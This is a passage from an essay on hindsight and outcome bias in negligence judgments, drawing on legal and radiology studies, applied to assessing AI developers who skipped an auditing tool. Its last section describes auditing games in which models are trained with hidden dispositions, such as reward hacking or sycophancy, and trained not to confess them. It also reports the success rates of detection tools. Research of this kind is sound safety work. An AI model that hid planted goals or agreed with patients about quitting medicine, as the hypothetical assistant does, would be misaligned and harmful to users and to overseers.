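The bad outcome lowered the rating of the physician who skipped the test by about 8 points, but ordering a test that could not help would have raised it by far more. This preference for testing is separate from outcome bias, because it appears even when nothing goes wrong. An AI developer who leaves out a weak auditing tool may therefore face disapproval that has little to do with the harm. A developer who runs a useless tool may also get credit for it, even after it misses the fault.

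Baron and Hershey repeated the X-ray cases with 29 students and stressed that the physician had all the information anyone could discover. They also dropped the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. Skipping the test scored −11.0 when the woman had cancer and −10.5 when she did not. An outcome bias remained across all the cases together, but it almost vanished for the skipped test. The evidence that people dislike skipped tests is therefore stronger than the evidence that a bad outcome increases their dislike.

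Another experiment used bets, so that nobody could suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. In one case, a man chose $200 for certain over an 80% chance of $300. The students rated his choice at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. Over all such pairs, the result of the option he turned down changed the ratings by 5 points on average, compared with about 10 points for the result of a gamble he took.

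Something similar happens when an investigator runs an unused tool on the saved model and reports that it finds the fault. Assessors learn what the rejected option would have produced, or at least what it produces for someone who knows where to look. The experiment suggests that this will make them think worse of the engineers' decision, even if they agree about how likely the tool was to succeed.

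### A flood that the city did not prevent

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias in a negligence case based on the Hand formula. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in the city of Duluth. The river normally freezes in winter, when no boats need the bridge to open. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cause about $1m of damage, so the operator was worth the money only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. The students' instructions included this threshold.

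Twenty-five students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before anything had happened. The other 51 heard it at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge during a sudden thaw, and the river had flooded a bakery. The same actors gave almost the same testimony in both versions. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never reached the height of the bridge. The current dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years, while a retired inspector thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years. The judge told the students at the trial to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

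At the hearing, 6 of the 25 students (24%) chose to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of the 51 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. So most of those who knew about the flood found the city negligent for making the same choice as three quarters of those who didn't know about it.

For 25 of the students at the trial, the judge added a warning. He reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways in which events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine the waste of paying someone to sit in a booth all winter watching for floods. Fourteen of these students (56%) held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 (58%) who heard no warning. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may have ignored the instruction or not carried it out, since nobody made them write down any alternative outcomes. (A later section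 covers methods that have worked better.)

The groups were too small to show that such warnings are useless. Allowing for chance, the warning could have reduced findings of liability by nearly 30 percentage points, or increased them. The evidence for a gap between the hearing and the trial is much stronger. The observed gap was 33 points, but its true size could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 points.

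The students also estimated the yearly chance of a flood. Those at the hearing who wanted to hire the operator put it at 15.9% on average, and those at the trial who held the city liable put it at 17.8%, not a significant difference. Among those who supported the city's choice, the averages were 7.0% at the hearing and 6.5% at the trial. So more students at the trial gave estimates above 10%, rather than all of them estimating a few points higher.

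Some participants may have decided that the city was to blame and then picked a risk estimate above 10% to match. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that their data cannot rule this out, though they see no reason to think it changed how hindsight affected the verdicts. If it did happen, part of what they measured could be outcome bias, since those participants would have reached a verdict before judging the risk.

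Combining these averages gives an overall estimate of roughly 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trial. This increase of about four points more than doubled the share of students who decided against the city, because the estimates were so close to the threshold. The medication company would be in a similar position if the loss were slightly below $64m, the figure at which leaving out the tool becomes unreasonable. A small overestimate of the risk would then reverse the verdict, but the same error would hardly matter if the tool had cost ten times as much.

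Kamin and Rachlinski mention other weaknesses. Their participants were students who decided alone, without deliberating as a real jury would. They also heard nothing about the plaintiff's burden of proof, which may have widened the gap. A trial also prompts people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that most lawsuits settle, so individuals often make the judgments that matter, and that the difference between judgments made in planning and at trial harms defendants whatever its cause.

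Part of the error may also lie with the people at the hearing, if they underestimated a danger that had not yet caused harm. The medication company's engineers could have made the same mistake. But the law requires only the care that seemed reasonable beforehand, so it would still be unfair for a defendant who met that standard to lose.

### Jurors, therapists, judges and physicians

The effect also appears outside student samples. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed jury-eligible citizens a video about a railway. Some judged whether the railway should obey an order to stop running trains on a section of track that had been declared hazardous. Others were told that an accident had happened there and judged whether the railway was liable for punitive damages. Almost every measure differed greatly between the two groups. Asking participants to act as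 jurors, instead of giving a personal opinion, made the effect on liability only slightly smaller.

*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) reviews several other experiments. In a mock trial by Stallard and Worthington, knowledge of the outcome raised findings of negligence from 29% to 57%, which is close to the result of the flood study. Lowe and Reckers asked members of a jury pool in Phoenix to rate the work of financial auditors. The average rating was 4.91 among people who were not told what happened to the audited company, and 2.97 among those told it had gone bankrupt.

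It is less clear whether worse harm leads to more blame. Hastie and colleagues found no difference in blame between an accident that caused $240,000 of damage and one that caused $24m. But Peters describes a study in which anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases of injury, and judgments that the care was appropriate fell by 31% when they believed the injury was permanent rather than temporary. He concludes that most studies link severity to fault, though the findings are inconsistent.

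LaBine and LaBine (1996), whose work Peters also summarises, asked participants to judge how therapists had handled potentially violent patients. Some participants read that the patient later became violent, some that he harmed nobody, and some nothing about the outcome. Those who read about the violence thought it more foreseeable than the other groups did. They were also more likely to say that the therapist had failed to take reasonable precautions, even though the therapist had taken some, such as alerting the police.

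The LaBines connect this to a real Michigan case in which a patient fatally shot his mother while she was trying to stop him from firing a gun. The only sign of danger to her was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier, which said he kept threatening her for money. The court decided she was a foreseeable victim. Similarly, an AI company's test records may contain thousands of slightly odd answers, and one of them will look like a warning after harm has occurred.

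Professional judges also seem to show hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) with 84 German judges, who had between one and eight years of trial experience. Each read a criminal case either with or without its harmful outcome. Judges who knew the outcome considered it more foreseeable and therefore found negligence more often.

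When Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked only whether some kind of harm was foreseeable, however, the two groups gave similar answers. The researchers suspect that the groups understood the question differently, because judges who knew the outcome would have had that harm in mind while the others had to imagine one. Whatever the explanation, an assessor should say exactly which harm she thinks the developer could have foreseen. For example, anyone might have predicted that a medical chat assistant would sometimes give bad advice, but it was much harder to predict that this one would agree with people who felt well and wanted to stop their medicine.

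Oeberst and Goeckenjan also argue that people develop the bias while working out why something happened, rather than through haste. People give weight to facts that fit the outcome and neglect those that don't. An investigator who spends months tracing the cause of the hospital admissions may therefore be more prone to the bias than someone who only skims the file.

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) tested 191 Dutch physicians, most of them emergency specialists. The physicians read four accounts of a patient's treatment, chosen to range from poor to excellent care. Each account had a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome, assigned at random. The table shows how many physicians called the care adequate in three of the cases.

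| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Reading about a bad outcome also made the risk look greater. In the abdominal pain case, physicians who had read about a bad outcome put its chance at 32%, compared with 15% for those who had read no outcome. Physicians' years of experience made no difference to their ratings of the care.

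A good outcome had the largest effect in the chest pain case, where it tripled the share of physicians who accepted poor care. Plaum and colleagues warn that hospitals that investigate only bad outcomes will miss poor care that happened to end well. Similarly, an AI company that releases a model carelessly may escape criticism if no harm results.

In the fourth case, a patient with a headache received excellent care, and the ending did not affect the ratings. This is weak evidence that a developer with an excellent record is safe from the bias, because there was only one case at each level of quality and the bad outcome in the headache case was rare. Plaum and colleagues think the physicians may have recognised its rarity whichever ending they read.

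### Whether courts should act on these findings

Some legal scholars want to change negligence law because of this research. According to Peters, Rachlinski proposed that courts rely more on industry custom, since a custom exists before the harm and hindsight cannot alter it. Others suggested requiring stronger proof from plaintiffs. Peters accepts that the biases are real but argues that such reforms would be premature because other features of the legal system already favour defendants.

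Jurors are often suspicious of people who sue. In a survey of jurors who had heard cases against businesses, four in five agreed that people are too quick to sue, and only a third thought that most people who sue have legitimate grievances. Juries also found for plaintiffs less often than judges did in product liability and malpractice cases, though Peters notes that judges and juries may hear different sorts of cases. In another study, doctors won 58% of the jury verdicts in cases that the insurer's own consultants had called indefensible.

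Most injured people never make a claim. Peters cites a Californian study that found that only one in ten negligently injured patients made a claim, and a New York study that found one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. Careless defendants therefore pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause, and hindsight bias may bring the total closer to what they should pay. Removing only the bias could make the law's incentives worse. This argument may apply strongly to chat assistants, whose users might never connect an injury to the advice they received.

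Peters also doubts that experiments tell us much about real trials. Jurors hear far more evidence than participants do, know that their verdict will affect real people, and must defend their views to one another. The few experiments on deliberation, with groups of three to five, found that it reduced hindsight bias slightly. In complicated cases, another error may favour the defendant, because people tend to underestimate how likely a system is to fail when a fault in any one of its many parts would be enough.

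Later experiments with German judges and Dutch physicians weaken the hope that professional training removes the bias. But none of the participants deliberated or decided a real case, so the results don't rebut Peters's point about trials. A better objection is that his argument concerns the legal system as a whole. It doesn't help a developer who took reasonable care and lost because of hindsight that most victims of other companies never sue. His argument is persuasive if negligence law exists mainly to give companies the right incentives, but less so if it exists to judge each defendant fairly.

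Even for incentives, hindsight bias and low claim rates need not cancel out. Kamin and Rachlinski expect hindsight bias to make potential defendants spend too much on precautions. Low claim rates could leave some companies spending too little while others, in industries where lawsuits are common, spend too much. It is also unclear whether jurors would show AI companies the sympathy they show doctors.

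Much of the judgment of AI developers takes place outside court. A journalist or critic who says that a company should have run a certain tool does not have to meet a burden of proof, persuade a jury, or hear from the company's lawyers. Because public criticism lacks the protections that Peters relies on, the experiments may describe it better than they describe trials.

### When the precaution might not have worked

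The flood study does not test whether hindsight makes people more confident that a precaution would have worked, which is the most important question for an unused detection tool. The student participants learned that raising the bridge would have freed the barge and prevented the flood, so they could be wrong only about the risk of a flood. The study measures how much hindsight inflates their estimate of that risk.

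Other experiments have the same limitation. Baron and Hershey told students how accurate the X-ray was. Plaum and colleagues asked physicians how likely a bad outcome had been, but not whether better care would have prevented it. None of these experiments involved an AI developer.

An assessor of the medication assistant can make both mistakes, and their effects multiply. Before the release, the auditing tool was worth $0.4m, given a loss of $50m, a 5% risk and a 16% chance that the tool would prevent it. If the assessor raises the risk to 9.5%, the tool's value rises to $0.76m. If she also assumes that the engineers would have found the disposition as easily as the investigator did, the chance of prevention rises to 36% and the tool seems to be worth about $1.7m. If she then corrected only her estimate of the risk, she would still value the tool at $0.9m, more than twice what it was worth.

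Dawson and colleagues' study of medical diagnosis, which Peters describes, suggests how large the second mistake could be. Physicians and medical students read about four patients and ranked five possible diagnoses for each. Among those who did not know the answer, 30% ranked the correct diagnosis first. Among those who knew it and tried to rank the diagnoses as they would have without it, 50% did. People who know what was wrong thus seem to overestimate how easily they would have detected it. They may not overestimate a tool's powers to the same degree.

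Peters also describes a mock trial about a mammogram that a doctor never ordered. The plaintiff asked what would have happened "if only" her doctor had ordered one, and the mock jurors strongly favoured her. Their preference disappeared in a later version in which the defence explained that medical standards did not require a mammogram. This shows that jurors will listen to evidence about custom, but it does not show whether they had exaggerated what the mammogram would have revealed. An AI company may find this defence harder to use, because there is often no settled custom about which auditing tools to run.

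Research on "if only" thoughts may explain why an investigator's demonstration could be so persuasive. In *Counterfactual Potency* (2011), Petrocelli and colleagues propose that the strength of such a thought depends on how likely the "if" seems, multiplied by how likely the "then" seems given the "if". They report that this product, which they call counterfactual potency, helps predict judgments of regret, causation and responsibility.

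When an investigator runs the unused tool himself, it becomes easy to imagine the engineers running it, and his success makes it seem almost certain that this would have prevented the harm. A critic may therefore feel that the tool would surely have worked when its real chance of preventing the harm was 16%. This is a prediction from the theory, not an experimental result. To test it, researchers could give mock jurors a tool's blind detection rate, tell only half of them about the harm, and ask everyone how likely the tool was to prevent it.

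## What radiology shows about findings missed the first time

*Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) describes a radiologist who read an elderly man's chest X-ray as normal. The man later fell ill, and another scan showed a mass that eventually killed him. When his family sued, a second radiologist had to say whether the mass was already visible on the first X-ray. The mass was visible, at least to someone who knew about it. The paper adds that such cases are common in radiology.

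The second radiologist was in much the same position as the investigator who runs the auditing tool on the medication assistant. Adrian Brady (2016) points out in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that hospitals keep their scans, so other people can re-examine almost everything a radiologist has done. Researchers can therefore show the same image to some people who know the outcome and to others who don't. Radiologists have measured both the blind and informed detection rates, for which the medication case used invented figures.

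### One mammogram, two readings

Harvey and colleagues (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast Carcinoma*, reviewed 152 earlier mammograms of 73 patients in whom a later mammogram had revealed a breast cancer too small to feel. Reviewers who did not know about the cancer saw evidence of it in 30 patients, or 41%. Reviewers who had the later mammogram saw it in another 25, bringing the total to 75%.

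Knowing the answer therefore raised the detection rate by a factor of about 1.8. In most of the 25 extra cases, the only sign was an asymmetric density, a patch of tissue that looks denser than the matching part of the other breast. Healthy breasts can have these too. Harvey and colleagues concluded that missing something visible in retrospect is not necessarily negligent, and that looking back when you already know the answer is unlike everyday screening.

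None of the earlier mammograms had led to a diagnosis, so the 41% measures how often a fresh reader with no inside knowledge catches what the original reader missed. An unused detection tool would serve a similar purpose, because it matters only for dispositions that the ordinary tests missed.

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne et al., 2000) reports a wider gap in a larger study. The study covered 427 mammograms that women had before the one that revealed their cancer. In retrospect, the cancer was visible on 286 (67%). Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome thought that only 115 (27%) justified calling the woman back for more tests.

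One of those rates includes every cancer that left a visible trace, while the other includes only those with traces that would have led a radiologist to act. A critic who says of an AI model that "the signs were there" may be right that they were visible, but a sign helps prevent harm only if someone acts on it. Part of the gap that Burhenne and colleagues found would therefore belong under A, not D, in the formula for the chance of prevention.

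Brady lists a lung cancer screening programme in which 90% of the cancers were visible in retrospect, one of them on a film taken 53 months earlier. Without a blind reading of the same films, we can learn almost nothing from such a figure about what a careful radiologist would have found.

*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* uses the category "minimal signs" for a cancer that reviewers can see in retrospect but that is too subtle to count as missed. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, review studies that sort interval cancers into categories of this kind. Interval cancers appear after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due. In a Spanish study of 1,012 such cancers, reviewers classed 23% as missed and 17% as showing minimal signs. Another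 48% had left no sign on the earlier mammogram, and 11% were of a type that mammograms do not show.

An audit can miss a disposition for the same reasons. Training may have added it after the audit, the tool may be unable to detect it, or the trace may be too faint for a reasonable engineer to act on. If AI faults were distributed like the Spanish cancers (there is no particular reason to think they are), most harms that followed a clean audit would not result from an auditor's mistake.

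### What informed readers get wrong

Higher detection rates are less impressive if informed readers also see tumours in healthy people. Littlefair and colleagues tested this with 12 radiologists and 40 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, according to Health Imaging. On the first reading, the radiologists knew only that each patient had had a cough for more than three weeks. Two weeks later they read the same images without realising they were the same. This time the researchers told them that every patient had later been diagnosed with lung cancer, and named the part of the lung where the tumour had appeared. This was untrue for the 20 healthy patients.

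The radiologists correctly located 35% of the tumours on the first reading and 45% on the second. But in the healthy patients, the average number of false marks in the named part of the lung rose from 4.2 per radiologist to 7.8. Outside the named part, their wrong marks on all 40 images fell from 219 to 68. The extra information seems to have concentrated their search on one place, where they found more of the real tumours but also saw more imaginary ones. (Everyone did the uninformed reading first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though hardly the extra false marks.)

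This supports the earlier assumption in the medication case that an investigator looking for one particular fault has a higher false alarm rate than engineers who are not looking for it.

About two thirds of the improvement came from the five faintest tumours. The radiologists located an average of 0.9 of these on the first reading and 2.1 on the second. For the seven most obvious tumours, the average rose only from 5.1 to 5.2. Dispositions that a developer's ordinary tests miss are more likely to resemble the faint tumours, so a search by people who already know what to look for may exaggerate a tool's power most in the cases that end in harm.

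Radiologists who don't know the outcome also raise false alarms. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, asked five radiologists to read 239 old examinations from a Norwegian screening trial without knowing the women's outcomes. The radiologists scored each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suspicious). At least two of the five gave a score of 2 or more to 43% of the 91 examinations of women whose next screening found cancer, and to 48% of the 90 examinations of women whose next screening was clear.

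So at this threshold, a flag was no evidence of cancer. The threshold was low, since a score of 2 meant "probably benign", and a stricter one would presumably have separated the groups better. Still, anyone who heard only the 43% might think that two in five of these cancers should have been caught. One radiologist scored 16 of the 91 examinations that preceded a cancer at 2 or more, and another scored 45 of them that high. A blind detection rate therefore depends on who used the tool, and an assessor should ask who the users were.

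The same five radiologists then discussed the cases with the later images and laboratory results available. They agreed that 17 of the 91 examinations (19%) were false negatives. This figure was lower than the one from the blind reading because they now had to agree that the finding was obvious, and they did not discuss any examination that all five had passed when reading blind. Reviewers who know the outcome do not always judge harshly. Much depends on whether they are looking for anything visible or for something that a competent colleague could not reasonably have overlooked.

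Even a vague expectation can change what people report. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study in which some radiologists read old mammograms during their normal work, unaware that anything was unusual, while others knew they were taking part in a review. The second group knew that some of the women had developed cancer, but not which ones. Of the 21 interval cancers, the second group flagged six more often than the first group did, and there was no difference for 14. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that an auditor who knows he is being tested will do somewhat better than an engineer on a normal working day.

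Schill and colleagues wanted to know whether knowledge changes what radiologists see, or only what they are willing to call suspicious. They showed 34 radiologists mammograms for three seconds each. Every image contained either a mass or a calcification (a small deposit of calcium), and the radiologists had to say which. Each image appeared at five levels of visual noise, sometimes from clearest to noisiest and sometimes the reverse. The radiologists saw six images in random order at each level, so that they could not repeat their last answer.

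The study measured accuracy as the probability that a radiologist would rate a random calcification as more like a calcification than a random mass, so guessing would score 0.5. On the noisiest images, radiologists who had not yet seen the clear version scored 0.55, and those who had scored 0.60. The difference is small, and there was no overall effect across the noise levels. But if knowledge alters perception itself, an expert who honestly tries to ignore what he knows may still see the tumour as visible.

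### Software that would have caught the cancer

Roughly as the investigator did with the medication company, Burhenne and colleagues also ran computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious features on a mammogram, on the stored images. It marked 89 of the 115 earlier cancers that the blinded panels had thought worth a recall. They concluded that the software could potentially have reduced the radiologists' misses by 77%. It also did not seem to increase recalls, since 14 radiologists called back 8.3% of women before they began using it and 7.6% afterwards.

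In routine American screening with film mammograms, however, using such software was associated with more false alarms and no better detection of invasive cancer. Overall sensitivity may have improved modestly, but by far less than tests on stored images had suggested.

A tool that marks 77% of missed cancers can make little difference because that figure measures only whether the software put a mark in the right place. To prevent 77% of the misses, radiologists would also have had to believe every correct mark, even though the software marks healthy tissue too. The investigator in the medication case also assumed that detecting a problem meant preventing it. Burhenne and colleagues at least used blinded panels to choose the cancers, and they still overestimated the benefit by a wide margin.

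The comparison with everyday practice was observational, so differences between clinics could have hidden some of the benefit. Still, the tool performed well on stored cases and less well than hoped in use. A demonstration of a detection tool on a saved copy of an AI model deserves similar caution, especially if the person giving it already knows what the model did.

### Once the jurors can see it

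The radiologist Leonard Berlin, whom Brady quotes, says these cases are hard to defend because even jurors can see an abnormality once somebody has pointed to it. It is then difficult to persuade them to excuse a trained, paid specialist who missed it, particularly if the patient may have died because of the delay. A chart showing that the feature "agrees about stopping medicines" was active during every harmful conversation could have the same effect on people who have never heard of a sparse autoencoder.

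Berlin also puts the average error rate at 3–5% in daily practice and at about 30% in retrospective studies. The rates differ at least partly because most scans in daily practice show no abnormality to miss, while retrospective studies tend to collect scans that do show one. A juror who hears about one missed tumour is considering a scan of the kind those studies collect, and may find it hard to believe that the radiologist's error rate in daily practice is a few per cent.

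A Wisconsin appeals court, also quoted by Brady, held that the question is whether the radiologist used the skill and care that a reasonable radiologist would use, not whether a reasonable radiologist should have detected the abnormality. A radiologist can follow every procedure, look carefully, and still miss something that is obvious afterwards, and the court said that such errors occur without negligence.

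Mock jurors do not always see it that way, and their verdicts change when software has looked at the scan too. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Michael Bernstein describes an experiment that he and his colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued over a missed abnormality. For 652 of them it was a brain bleed, and for the other 682 it was a cancer. Each group had five versions of the story. The table shows how many participants sided with the plaintiff in each, as given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

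| What participants learned about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of participants who sided against the radiologist was almost 17 points higher when the AI found the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was slightly lower than with no AI, but that difference could easily have been chance. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong lowered the share by 24 points when the AI had found the bleed and by 16 when it had missed it. In the cancer story, the same information lowered the share by only 6 and 7 points. With about 135 people in each group, differences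 that small may be noise.

Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that is always right, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That may be so, but the harsher verdict in the fourth row is not obviously an error, because the AI had warned the radiologist. It's also not obvious that the milder verdict in the fifth row is a correction. If half of the AI's alarms are genuine, a flagged patient has an even chance of a brain bleed, which seems a very good reason to look again.

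The 1% figure is also compatible with a high rate of missed bleeds. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 10 of those and 10 healthy scans. Half of its alarms are then false and about 1% of its all-clears are wrong, as in the vignettes, but it misses half of all bleeds. Participants who took the 1% to mean that the AI hardly ever misses a bleed would have been wrong.

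A developer's lawyer could exploit this by choosing which error figure to give the jury. The auditing tool in the medication case flags 20% of sound models, but about 90% of its alarms are false because few models have the disposition. Jurors might more readily forgive an engineer for ignoring the tool if they hear that it is "wrong nine times out of ten" than if they hear that it "wrongly flags one sound model in five". The plaintiff's lawyer would presumably prefer the second phrase. Bernstein's team found that such figures can change verdicts, but they tested only one way of stating the error in each condition, so they could not tell which figures make verdicts more accurate.

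The same team published another experiment in 2026, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. They gave 282 mock jurors the case of the brain bleed, which the AI correctly flagged in both versions. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alarm. In the other, he read it before the alarm and again after it. He saw no bleed in either version. Nearly 75% of participants thought he had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice.

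The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, and the second look changed nothing. Under the Wisconsin court's approach, the second look is still relevant because reading a scan twice is evidence of care. A more cynical reading is that a second look only appears careful, and the experiment did not examine participants' reasons. With about 140 people in each group, the real effect could be roughly 11 to 33 points.

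Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that such verdicts will make disagreeing with the AI so legally dangerous that radiologists will stop doing it, causing patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. AI developers could face the same pressure if courts treated every alarm they overruled as proof of carelessness. In the medication case, acting on every alarm was worth the money, but it would not be if the harm were rarer or milder.

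### From scans to AI models

None of the mock jurors judged a radiologist who had left the software switched off. In every version with an AI, the AI had already examined the scan. The closest equivalent to that radiologist is a developer who ran the auditing tool, saw an alarm and released the model anyway. The version with no AI is not equivalent to an unused tool either, because participants in that group never learned that any software could have found the bleed.

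A fairer test would add a version in which the hospital owned the software but the radiologist did not run it, and the plaintiff's expert later ran it and found the bleed. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments disliked skipped tests and judged people more harshly when a rejected option would have worked, so this radiologist might be judged more harshly than one who had no software. Whether he would be judged more harshly than one who ignored an alarm is unknown. If he were judged less harshly than the one who ignored an alarm, developers would have a legal reason not to run tools whose alarms might later be used against them.

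The experiments also had no group in which the patient was unharmed. They therefore show how information about a detector affects blame among people who know the patient was harmed, but not how much of the blame was due to that knowledge.

The Wisconsin court's reasoning helps a developer who ran a detection tool but missed what it showed. If the medication company's engineers had run the tool properly and overlooked the crucial feature, they could claim an error of perception. Since they never ran it, they would have to defend that decision instead, and radiology offers less guidance there because nobody doubts that a radiologist must look at the scan.

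A scan is a fixed record, so a radiologist who knows about a tumour only has to find any mark it left on the film. An auditor of an AI model has to produce the evidence as well as read it. If an engineer never asks the model about quitting medicines, she will not see the answer that would have revealed the problem. Knowing what to look for therefore probably improves detection more in audits than in mammograms, although the radiology studies cannot show how much more.

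People searching for one thing can miss another, even in a still image. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to notice it. Anyone told to look for a gorilla would have found it immediately. Auditors checking a model for political bias, for example, could likewise miss its tendency to agree with patients, which would be obvious to someone looking for it.

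Finding something can also end a search too early. Brady reports a classification of 1,269 radiological errors. In 42% of them, the radiologist did not report a visible abnormality. In another 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. Similarly, an auditor who discovers that a model mentions goblins unusually often may feel that the audit is complete.

In other cases the radiologist sees the abnormality but thinks it harmless. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* calls this misinterpretation, as opposed to misperception. According to Brady, failures to see the abnormality account for 60–80% of radiological errors. The balance may be different for interpretability tools, which can display a labeled feature and still leave the engineer to work out whether it matters. In that case, a record that the tool displayed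 the feature would prove less than a jury might suppose.

Radiology has a long record of measured errors, which AI auditing mostly lacks. A biopsy can establish whether a patient had cancer, and screening programmes can follow thousands of women to see what their radiologists missed. A radiologist's lawyer can therefore tell the jury how often competent radiologists overlook tumours like the one in the case. A developer's lawyer needs similar error rates for auditing tools, but no test comparable to a biopsy can establish whether a released model has a harmful disposition that nobody has noticed yet. The error rates have to be measured on models whose dispositions someone already knows.

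## Blind tests of auditing tools on AI models with planted dispositions

In an auditing game, one team of researchers trains a disposition into a model, and an auditor who has not been told what it is tries to find it. Because the team planted the disposition, it knows the right answer and can score the auditor, much as doctors can use a biopsy to check a radiologist's reading.

### How an auditing game works

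The first team chooses a disposition, such as agreeing with users even when they are wrong, and writes training material for it. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the disposition, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents that described the assistant as having the disposition. The first team then checks that the model behaves as intended.

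Many of these models reveal their planted dispositions when an auditor asks. Before any further training, the models that had learned from documents confessed in about 51% of Sheshadri and colleagues' test prompts, and those that had learned from conversations confessed in about 9%. The team therefore trained every model not to confess, and the stronger of its two methods reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

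The auditor then receives the model, a set of tools and a limited budget. When the budget runs out, the auditor submits one or more guesses, and a judge compares them with the disposition the first team planted. The share of successful attempts is a blind detection rate for that auditor with those tools.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game with human auditors in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden goal of reward hacking, or earning high scores in ways its trainers did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the goal. With only four teams, the true success rate for similar auditors could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

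More games with human auditors would narrow that range slowly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and that there are few expert auditors to recruit. An AI auditor can start afresh as often as researchers like, so Anthropic gave the Marks game to one that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many of these auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

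Part of this gain comes from making more attempts. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the four. Both figures may also slightly overstate the auditor's ability, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing it.

A critic could quote 75%, 42% or 13% as the chance of finding the same disposition in the same model, depending on who was looking and how much effort they made.

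### Success rates by tool

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues made them by planting each of 14 dispositions in Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available language model, with four combinations of training methods. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) during an investigation and then had to narrow its findings to ten guesses. Another language model counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right. The auditor made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

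The auditor could hold ordinary conversations with the model in every attempt. The table shows how often it succeeded with conversation alone, and with some of the tools added.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
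| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Petri is a program that holds many test conversations with a model and picks out the most worrying ones.

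The best tool raised the success rate by 22.5 points over ordinary chat. The developer had probably chatted with its model too, so an assessor who sees the 58% figure should credit the unused tool only with what it would have added. The same three techniques added nothing when the auditor had to write its own prompts, so an assessor also needs to know which version of a tool the developer could have used.

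Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate by 13 points. An engineer who had added this tool would have been less likely to find the disposition, though people tend to assume that an extra tool can only help.

Interpretability tools had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession, five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average for any type of model.

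Even so, they sometimes made a large difference. On one model planted with scepticism about proposals to regulate AI, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which displayed features about AI governance. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 attempts and the best prompting tools in 15. A critic could fairly say that an interpretability tool would have caught the problem, but someone with no interest in interpretability could have caught it with prompting tools.

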